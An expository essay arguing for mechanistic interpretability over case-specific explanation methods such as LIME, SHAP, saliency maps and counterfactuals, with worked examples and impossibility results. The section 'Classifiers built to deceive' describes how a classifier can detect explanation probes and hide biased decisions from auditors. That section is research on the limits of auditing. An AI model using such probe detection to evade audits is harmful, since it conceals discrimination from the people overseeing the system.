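# Case-Specific and Holistic Explanation of Neural Networks: The Argument for Mechanistic Interpretability as a General Programme

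## Background: what is opaque about a trained network

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automated training procedure sets, and only partly on code that a programmer writes. Some recommend music or support medical decisions, and the large language models behind chatbots are also neural networks. Since nobody chooses the numbers, even the people who build a network often cannot explain why it produced a given output. The research field of explainable AI developed in response to this problem. Most of its methods explain one output at a time, by identifying the inputs that mattered to it or the changes to the input that would have altered it. A smaller line of research, mechanistic interpretability, explains a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it and working out how those parts interact.

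In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that case-specific explanations each answer one narrow question for one person, and that no number of them will show how a sufficiently complex network works as a whole. They argue that society needs this wider understanding for purposes such as safety, and that researchers should seek it through coordinated work on the network's mechanisms.

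### Weights, activations and what designers know

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w · x + b)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which are fixed after training. The outputs a are its activations, which depend on the input. The activations of a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

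Training usually starts with random values for the network's parameters, which may number in the billions. The network processes an example, a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one, and a learning algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the parameters have values that let the network do the task well.

According to Kästner and Crook, designers typically specify the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the connections between them, the function σ, the loss function and the learning algorithm, including settings such as the learning rate. The items that describe the network itself make up its architecture. Nobody specifies which neurons come to respond to what during training, or which groups of neurons come to carry out a job together. This organisation is the network's learned structure, and it is what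 Kästner and Crook want explained.

Developers normally have a complete list of a network's weights, yet Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, observes that they are often the first to ask for an explanation. One difficulty is that parameters interact nonlinearly, so the effect of one weight depends on the others. Another is that many networks learn representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual parameters, so someone reading the weights one by one is working at too fine a level of detail. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows an illustration of this second difficulty from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already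 had the concept of temperature, whereas researchers studying a trained network also have to find the higher-level concepts.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of pixel values. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. A filter slides across the image and, at every position, computes the dot product of its weights with the pixels beneath, plus a bias. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The filter uses the same weights at every position because a pattern such as an edge can appear anywhere. Filters in the next layer slide over these maps, which lets the network combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Much of the early mechanistic work is on InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that InceptionV1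 has detectors of wheels and windows that combine into a detector of cars.

Transformers are the architecture of today's language models. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns each token a vector, a list of d numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the state after layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as

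h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position in the text separately. Attention moves information between positions, and the component that does it is the attention head. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by means of three learned matrices. The weight that position t gives to position s depends on the dot product of the query at t with the key at s, divided by the square root of the vectors' length; a function called softmax then turns the scores for t into positive numbers that sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, passes the average through a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at t.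 At the word "she", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on an earlier name and so bring information about that person forward. Each layer runs many heads in parallel. Since the components all write by addition, researchers can split the state at any layer into the contributions of single heads and MLPs, which is one reason the architecture lends itself to mechanistic study.

### Features, circuits and superposition

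A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve. Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, the simplest case being a single neuron. Barez and colleagues accept a candidate feature only if its activation correlates with the presence of the property and changing that activation changes what the network does. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable function. The wheel and window detectors, the car detector and the weights between them form a small circuit. In transformers, the parts may also be attention heads or whole MLP blocks.

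Many neurons stand for more than one feature, which makes circuits harder to find. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To look for a common element, they generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared property. They call such neurons polysemantic. Connections between these neurons are even harder to interpret, because when a neuron with five features feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations between features.

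One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal case. Suppose a network has to pass two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, through a single number h. It can store the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the readings are correctly 1 and 0. When only the second is present, h is −1 and the readings are correctly 0 and 1. When both are present, h is 0 and both readings are 0, so neither feature is recovered.

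Whether a network benefits from sharing h between two features depends on how rare the features are. If each occurs independently in 5 per cent of inputs, the two coincide in one input out of 400, whereas a network that used h for the first feature alone would miss the second in one input out of 20. Elhage and colleagues found this effect of rarity in small networks they trained. With five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were common. When the features were rare and equally important, it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon.

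Elhage and colleagues ran these experiments on tiny networks with artificial data, and called it very unclear what carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers have observed such neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them.

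### Opacity relative to a person and a purpose

Most philosophers in this debate start from a definition of opacity as a relation between a system and an agent, though people often call a network a black box as if opacity were a property of the network alone. Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know every "epistemically relevant" element of it at t. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X, given its nature, could not know them all. Humphreys says only that what makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process. For machine learning, Zednik counts an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another step or the system's output. Kästner and Crook adopt the idea and count as epistemically relevant any robust pattern that underlies or maintains the system's behaviour and bears on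 what the agent wants to know.

Zednik's example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to a bank's customers from data such as income, date of birth and home address. A teller who enters the data has to know the date format and which output to pass on. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that a score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against her, such as her low income. None of them needs to know about the network's weights. A regulator, however, must find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk, and an engineer told to remove that association must find the internal variables that carry it. The same network can therefore be clear enough to the teller but opaque to the regulator.

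This definition both helps and limits Kästner and Crook's thesis. It commits them to saying that for many people a case-specific explanation removes all the opacity, and they accept this. Their claim has to rest on agents with larger purposes, above all those who must answer for how a system will behave on untested inputs. Such an agent would struggle even to list the relevant elements. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) raises a similar worry against Humphreys. It cites the philosophers' frame problem, the difficulty of telling in advance which pieces of knowledge will matter, and suggests that knowing all the relevant elements may therefore be impossible. Taken strictly, that would make nearly every complicated process opaque to everyone, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. But a weaker version seems right, and it fits Kästner and Crook's remark that fewer elements count as relevant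 where the stakes are low, as when a person choosing songs doesn't need to know what she has left out.

### Two lines of research

Methods for explaining single decisions took their present form in the 2010s. Simonyan and colleagues (2014) measured how sensitive an image classifier's output was to each pixel and displayed the result as a map over the image. LIME (2016) fits a simple model around one prediction, and SHAP (2017) uses Shapley values from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Work on counterfactual explanations, also from 2017, aimed to tell people which change in their data would have led to a different decision. All of these methods are for someone who has a question about a particular output.

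Researchers have studied the internals of neural networks since at least the 1980s. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that hidden units, the neurons between input and output, can learn to encode recognisable features of the concepts a network deals with. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman tracked how the hidden state of a small language network changed from word to word through a sentence. After deep learning began to succeed in practice, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) visualised the filters of an image classifier and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Karpathy and colleagues (2015) found single neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Between 2016 and 2019 many researchers used probing, which means training small classifiers to test whether a property such as a word's part of speech can be predicted from a layer's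 activations.

Today's field grew directly out of a group of articles in the online journal Distill. Olah and colleagues published their work on visualising features there in 2017, and in 2020 *Zoom In* began the Circuits thread, an open collection of short articles on individual features and circuits, with critical comments from other experts. The thread includes the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 that Kästner and Crook use as their model case. Researchers then applied the approach to language models. They described induction heads (2022), pairs of attention heads that help a model learn from examples in its own input, and then a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence (2023). By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations in terms of a large dictionary of features, to extract features from models with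 billions of parameters.

The name "mechanistic interpretability" became common only as these scattered efforts merged, and what it covers is still changing. Barez and colleagues define it by method. They require an analysis to examine a network's internals and intervene on them, for example by deleting or replacing an activation to see what changes. Probing alone does not qualify, because a classifier may detect a property in the activations even if the network never uses that property.

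## Case-specific explanation methods: what they compute and what they reveal

A case-specific explanation starts from one input x and a model's output f(x). LIME, Shapley values and gradient saliency score each part of the input by its influence on that output. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have produced a different output. Papers on these methods usually call the parts of the input "features", but in mechanistic research the word refers to features inside the network.

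### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Their idea was that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost like a linear model close to a single input. To explain the classification of a text, LIME first represents it as a list x′ of ones, one for each word. It then deletes words at random to produce thousands of altered texts z, each with its own list z′ of ones and zeros, and runs the model on all of them. Altered texts that are closer to the original count for more, according to the weight

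π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g(z′) = w · z′ to the results, by choosing

ξ(x) = argmin_g [ Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g) ]

The sum is the weighted squared error of g as an approximation of f, and Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed g at most K words with non-zero weights, so that a person could understand the result at a glance. For images, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words, and greys them out instead of deleting them.

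The choice of words or patches limits what LIME can express. For example, no patch can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". The linear fit will also be poor if the model is strongly nonlinear even near x, though the user can measure how well it fits on the altered samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the linear model introduces its own uncertainty, which users can easily overlook.

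### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the p inputs in a set N, and the winnings are the difference between this output and an average one. For any subset T of the inputs, let

val(T) = E[f(x_T, X_{N∖T})]

This is the average output when the inputs in T keep the values they have in x and the others vary as they do in some baseline population. The Shapley value of input j is

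φ_j = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{j}} [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] · [ val(T ∪ {j}) − val(T) ]

One switches the inputs from their baseline values to their values in x, one after another, and records how much the output changes when input j is switched. φ_j is the average of that change over all possible orders.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method has all four of these properties. The values add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output. Two inputs that make the same difference to every subset receive the same value. An input that never makes a difference receives zero. If a model is the sum of two other models, each input's value is the sum of its values in those two models.

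Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a practical tool called SHAP. There are 2^p subsets to evaluate, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, which makes it impractical when there are many inputs. SHAP's general version therefore fits a weighted linear model to a sample of altered inputs, much as LIME does, and assumes that the inputs are independent. When they aren't, it runs the model on improbable cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

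### Gradient saliency

For an image classifier whose score for a class is S(x), the gradient ∂S/∂x contains one number for each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Computing the gradient takes a single backward pass, the same operation that training uses. Simonyan and colleagues, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), found that maps of these numbers could help outline objects without a separate model trained for that job.

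Where a score has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for pixels that matter a great deal. Integrated gradients, a later method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to x:

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x̄_j) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_j dα

Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU, which produces much sharper pictures. GradCAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and highlights coarser regions.

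### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the answer to a search for an input x′ that is as close as possible to x and has a desired output y′. One can find it by minimising

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures how large the change is and a larger λ forces the output closer to y′. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions under European data protection law. They had three purposes in mind: to help people understand a decision, contest it, or alter future ones.

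### A worked loan decision

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income and debt, both in thousands of euros, and on years at their current address. The score is income plus years minus debt, but if income is below 30, debt counts double. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 25. An applicant with an income of 24, a debt of 10 and one year at her address scores 24 + 1 − 20 = 5, so the bank rejects her. The baseline is a typical customer with an income of 40, a debt of 4 and five years at the same address, who scores 41.

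The Shapley values must sum to the difference of −36. Starting from the typical customer, lowering income to 24 reduces the score from 41 to 21, a change of −20. If debt has already risen to 10, the same step reduces the score from 35 to 9, a change of −26, because the larger debt now counts double. Each situation arises in half of the possible orders, so the Shapley value for income is the average, −23. The value for debt is likewise the average of −6 and −12, which is −9. Years at the address changes the score by −4 in every order, so its value is −4.

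| | Income | Debt | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 24 | 10 | 1 |
| Typical customer | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| Shapley value | −23 | −9 | −4 |
| Gradient at the applicant | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Value needed for a loan, the rest unchanged | 34 | 0 | 21 |

Income matters most by Shapley value, at more than twice the figure for debt. The gradient ranks debt first, because each additional thousand euros of debt lowers her score by two points. A LIME-style linear fit restricted to incomes below 30 would find the same slopes as the gradient. The counterfactuals rank the two equally, since she could get the loan either by earning 10,000 more or by paying off a debt of 10,000. All these numbers are correct, but they differ because the Shapley values compare her with a typical customer, the gradient concerns tiny changes, and the counterfactuals concern the nearest approval. If she took the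 Shapley values of −23 for income and −9 for debt as advice, she would wrongly conclude that paying off her debt was a much weaker option than earning more.

The applicant learns what set her apart and what she could do about it. She doesn't learn that there is a threshold at 30, or how the bank would treat a person in different circumstances. The figures also wouldn't help the regulator in Zednik's example, who has to find out whether the system penalises people born abroad. The number of years at an address might well be a proxy for recent immigration, but the −4 doesn't show whether it is. In this example anyone can answer such questions by reading the rule, but a trained network doesn't come with a rule that people can read.

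### What the methods have achieved

In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people choose the better of two classifiers. They trained the first to tell "Christianity" from "Atheism" in newsgroup postings, and it scored 94 per cent on held-out postings. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group. The researchers then removed many such words and trained a second classifier. It scored 88.6 per cent on the postings, but 69 per cent on new web pages about the two subjects, compared with 57.3 per cent for the first. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have favoured the classifier that did worse on new web pages. Most crowd workers with no training in machine learning picked the better one after seeing six explanations for each classifier, each with up to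 six words. They also did well with explanations from a simpler method that removed words one by one.

Other crowd workers then improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. After three rounds, which took each participant about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers generalised much better to the web pages.

In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students had seen LIME's explanations, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, but the effect is large, and people need to catch this kind of fault. The fault was also simple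 enough to show with a few highlighted patches.

Counterfactuals have a different strength in that anyone who can run the model can check them by entering the changed values. The statement that this applicant would have received the loan with an income of 34,000 is therefore true of the current model. It may still be bad advice, because she may have to move house for the better-paid job, which would reset her years at the address, and the bank may replace the model before she reapplies. Kästner and Crook count both LIME and counterfactuals as successes. They value counterfactuals for giving people some control over decisions made by algorithms.

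### Saliency maps that survive randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, with random ones in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the saliency map after each step with the original. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the false labels. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to their correct labels, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

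Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation produced the same maps however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. With integrated gradients, the signs of the map's values became unrelated to those in the original map almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no trained model. A viewer may easily mistake the highlighted edges of a bird for the features the network used.

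*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the outcome depends on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A method that fails on ordinary photographs may therefore still be useful on other images. But the failure is a serious problem for a debugging tool, because it means nobody could tell from the maps of those photographs whether the network had been trained. Researchers still use the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

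### Classifiers built to deceive

LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. It presented a classifier with a detector that sends inputs that look real to a biased part, and inputs that look like something LIME or SHAP would generate to a harmless part.

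They tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, crime data for 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applications. The biased part used only race for the defendants and communities, and only gender for the loan applications. When the harmless part used a single irrelevant input, LIME ranked that input first in 100 per cent of test cases for the defendants and communities, and ranked the loan rate first in 91 per cent of the German cases. SHAP was somewhat more resistant. The trick moved race or gender out of first place in 84 per cent of cases for the defendants, 100 per cent for the communities and 85 per cent for the loan applications. When the harmless part used two irrelevant inputs, the figures for the defendants and communities fell to 67 and 71 per cent.

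The classifiers built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions on real people as the biased original, but those built to fool SHAP agreed with it in only 75 to 91 per cent of cases, so hiding the discrimination from SHAP also removed some of it. The attack also requires a developer who intends to cheat, and work on defences continues, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). But audits exist partly to catch such developers, and an auditor who relied on these explanations alone would have approved classifiers that based their decisions only on race.

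### Disagreement between methods

Two methods can give different answers without anyone being dishonest, as the loan example shows. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84 per cent said they had met such disagreements in their daily work. They had no accepted way to decide which explanation to believe.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more closely. This changes the network to fit the methods, which may be worthwhile if it makes the network simpler. However, two methods can agree and both be wrong.

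A mathematical preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), traces one source of disagreement to the data. If income and rent rise and fall together, one model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on rent. A ranking of features that is faithful to each model will then change when the bank retrains and gets the other model. A ranking that never changes must either be wrong about one of the models or leave income and rent unranked. The preprint proves in general that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under such conditions.

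### When attribution is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove the most far-reaching of these negative results. It concerns any method Φ with two properties. The method is *complete* if its values add up to the difference between this output and the average over the baseline population μ:

Σ_j Φ(f, μ, x)_j = f(x) − E_{X∼μ}[f(X)]

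An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take a single input, it gives each input the value it would give if that input's function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both linear and complete, but a plain gradient isn't complete.

The user wants to know how the output changes as input j varies within a distance δ of its present value x_j. She might ask, for instance, whether it rises or falls. The theorem has two conditions:

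1. The possible values of input j include an open interval that contains the whole range from x_j − δ to x_j + δ, and the baseline gives positive probability to the part of the interval outside that range.
2. The class of models is rich enough. For each local behaviour that the user wants to tell apart, it contains every function that behaves this way within the range, whatever the other inputs are, and consists of two linear pieces outside it.

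Now let the user apply any test she likes to the attributions. Call its lowest probability of a correct answer, over all models with one behaviour, its specificity, and the corresponding figure for the other behaviour its sensitivity. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin, without looking at the attributions, achieves 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

For a model with a single input, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. One model can rise near x and another can fall, and changing each curve further away from x can give its average any value. The two models can therefore have the same attribution but opposite behaviour at the point the user cares about. With more inputs, one can use models that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the single-input case.

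The failure therefore depends on how flexible the class of models is. A ReLU network can produce such curves with only one input and a handful of neurons. The usual attributions are reliable for linear models, which cannot produce such curves even with a million inputs. Kästner and Crook's argument is about networks that are complex enough, but the theorem does not support a threshold of size, since the failure already occurs in quite small networks.

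It is also a worst-case result, so networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular problems, but on images every method was close to guessing. The theorem therefore seems to describe what happens in practice, at least for these two questions.

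People do use attributions to answer these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Their theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times near x. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, more than 90 per cent of the time and with no false alarms, whether a model depends on ten pixels where a watermark might appear, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs considered together.

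### Language models and long outputs

A loan model returns one number, but a language model returns a text. To apply any of these attribution methods, one has to choose a number that stands for the text, and a natural choice is the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer y given the prompt x:

log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Each term is the model's prediction of one token from the prompt and the preceding answer tokens, so earlier parts of the answer act as inputs to later ones. Suppose a model summarises a contract, writing first that it runs for three years from 2026 and then that it ends in 2029. If we delete the clause on duration from the prompt but keep the answer fixed, "2029" remains likely because "three years" is still in the answer. The attribution will then show little influence from the clause, even though it mattered most. Letting the model write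 a new answer avoids this problem, but we then have to compare two different texts, with no obvious way to measure the difference.

The amount of computation grows as well. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 subsets. Treating it as 20 paragraphs reduces this to about a million, but the explanation is coarser and each subset still requires a run of a very large model. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered inputs in one of their timing examples, and explaining a single prediction of an image network took them about ten minutes. A gradient needs only one backward pass, but it describes the effect of tiny changes to the vectors that represent the tokens, and a tiny change to the vector for "three" doesn't turn it into the vector for another word.

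Faithfulness is harder to judge for text than for tabular data. Prompts with missing words are unlike the text a model normally receives, and Slack and colleagues exploited the same kind of mismatch. Bilodeau and colleagues assume continuous inputs and say that their proof would extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent. For a time, attention weights seemed to avoid these problems, since the model computes them anyway. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers soon disputed whether attention was enough to explain what a model does, much as they had disputed saliency maps.

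### Judging a tool by its question

Defenders of these methods can reply that critics should judge each method by the question it was designed to answer. Kästner and Crook accept much of this reply, and Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to define the task first also supports it.

The reply deals well with much of the disagreement between methods. In the loan example, the disagreement disappears once the applicant knows what each number measures. The reply also defends counterfactuals, and gradients for very small changes. It does less to defend SHAP, because people commonly use SHAP to tell whether an input matters and which way to change it, and SHAP did no better than guessing on those questions. It doesn't help against Slack and colleagues' attack, because auditors use LIME and SHAP to check things like whether a classifier relies on race, and the explanations gave the wrong answer.

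## Local, global and holistic explanation

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction, and global if it concerns a model's behaviour over all its inputs. LIME and SHAP give local explanations, but an auditor who asks whether a classifier relies on race wants a global one. Kästner and Crook add a third term, holistic, for an explanation that captures the entire functional structure of a trained model, meaning which parts do which jobs and how they work together to produce the outputs. They expect such an explanation to consist of diagrams with accompanying text.

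A global explanation applies to more inputs than a local one. A holistic explanation also has a different subject, which is what goes on inside the network. Kästner and Crook grant that an ideal global method could produce a holistic explanation, but they say no existing one comes close. Their example is the partial dependence plot, which textbooks list as a global method.

### Partial dependence plots

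A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. To draw one for income, we give every customer in the data the same income v, leave their other details as they are, run the model on all of them and average the results. We then repeat this for other values of v. With n customers, the height of the curve for input j is

PD_j(v) = (1/n) Σ_i f(v, x_{i,−j})

where x_{i,−j} stands for the other details of customer i.

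The bank in the loan example scores people by income plus years at their address minus debt, and counts debt double if income is below 30. If its customers have an average debt of 4 and an average of five years at their address, the curve for income is v − 3 below 30 and v + 1 from 30 upwards. The four-point jump reveals the threshold, which none of the explanations for the rejected applicant did. However, the curve would look the same if the bank deducted four points from everyone with an income below 30. A customer below the threshold with no debt would lose nothing under the real rule and four points under the other, and she couldn't tell from the plot which rule the bank uses.

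The curve for debt has a different problem, which is that its slope is not correct for any actual customer. If a fifth of the customers earn less than 30, the curve falls by 1.2 points for each additional thousand euros of debt, but the fall for each customer is either one point or two.

Averaging can even make an important input look irrelevant. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, generated 1,000 data points from the formula

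y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · [x₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if x₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and all three inputs vary evenly between −1 and 1. Raising x₂ lowers y in half of the cases and raises it just as steeply in the other half. They trained a model on these data, and its partial dependence plot for x₂ was nearly flat.

They drew a separate curve for each data point instead of the average, which made the rising and falling groups easy to see. They did the same for a model of house prices in Boston. On average, the age of the homes in a district hardly affected the predicted price. The individual curves showed that the predicted price rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell with age where they had few. *VINE* (2019) notes that one could nominally class these curves as a local method, because each belongs to one data point. Whether such curves count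 as a local or a global explanation can therefore depend on whether they are averaged.

All of these curves come from running the model on altered inputs and recording the outputs. We could draw them without knowing whether the model was a neural network or a lookup table, which is why Kästner and Crook consider them far from a holistic explanation.

### Building a global picture from local explanations

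Ribeiro and colleagues warned that an explanation can be accurate near one input and wrong about the model as a whole. They nevertheless thought that people could get a fair impression of a model from a few well-chosen local explanations, and they proposed a way to choose them. LIME first explains every document in a collection. Let W_ij be the size of the weight it gives to word j in document i, ignoring the sign. The importance of a word is I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), so words that matter in many documents score highly. If the user is willing to read B explanations, the method looks for a set V of at most B documents that maximises

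c(V) = Σ_j I_j · [W_ij > 0 for some document i in V]

Each word counts only once, however many of the chosen documents it helps to explain, so the method favours documents whose explanations differ. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but repeatedly adding the document that increases c most achieves at least 63 per cent of the maximum c.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with simulated users, who had to choose between two classifiers whose accuracy was almost equal on the validation data but differed by at least 5 per cent on new data. The users picked the better classifier more often when explanations were selected in this way than when they were selected at random, especially when they saw only a few. The crowd workers who compared the two newsgroup classifiers also did much better with explanations selected in this way than with random ones.

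The formula limits what the selection can show. W ignores signs, so a word that counts towards "Christianity" in one document and against it in another is treated as covered once the user has seen either document. No choice of documents will reveal that the model behaves oddly on a kind of text that isn't in the collection.

Another approach is to compute Shapley values for everyone in a dataset and average their absolute values for each input. This gives one number per input, which analysts often show as a bar chart. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, point out that this number combines how large an effect is with how common it is. An input that changes the score of only one person in a hundred, by 10 points, gets an average of 0.1, and so does an input that changes everybody's score by 0.1.

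Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality from the medical records of 14,407 Americans. Some medical tests had little importance on average but greatly increased the predicted risk of a few people, so they plotted a dot for each person instead of a bar for the average. They also plotted the Shapley values for blood pressure against blood pressure itself, and found that the same high reading, such as 180, raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

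They had developed a fast, exact way to compute Shapley values for models built from decision trees, which made such plots practical. They also used it to monitor a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of how much one room's label contributed to the error showed when the swap began. For this purpose, many local explanations together were more useful than a single global figure.

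Suppose someone computes exact Shapley values for every possible input, without averaging them across inputs. The values for each input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output, so if she also knows the average, she can work out every output. She could learn nothing more about the model from an explanation based only on its outputs, but she still wouldn't know how the model computes them.

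### Two networks that compute the same function

Here are two small networks that both return the larger of two numbers:

A(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

B(x₁, x₂) = ½ [ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

Network A starts with x₁ and, if x₂ is larger, adds the difference. In network B, the first two terms in the brackets always equal x₁ + x₂, and the last two equal the distance between x₁ and x₂. Half the sum plus half the distance is again the larger number. For the input (3, 5), A computes 3 + 2 and B computes ½(8 − 0 + 0 + 2), and both return 5.

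Since A and B agree on every input, they have the same partial dependence plots, Shapley values and counterfactuals. LIME also gives the same explanation for both if it uses the same altered inputs. Guided backpropagation can give different results for A and B because it discards negative gradients inside the network. Both networks return −3 for the input (−3, −5), where the true gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Guided backpropagation gives these values for A but ½ and −½ for B, which shows that a method can depend on a network's internals without explaining them.

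We can see the difference in mechanism by deleting the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which both networks contain. If we then enter (3, 5) again, A returns 3 and B returns 4. Whenever x₂ is larger, A returns x₁ and B returns the average of the two inputs. When x₁ is larger, the deletion has no effect because the unit is already zero.

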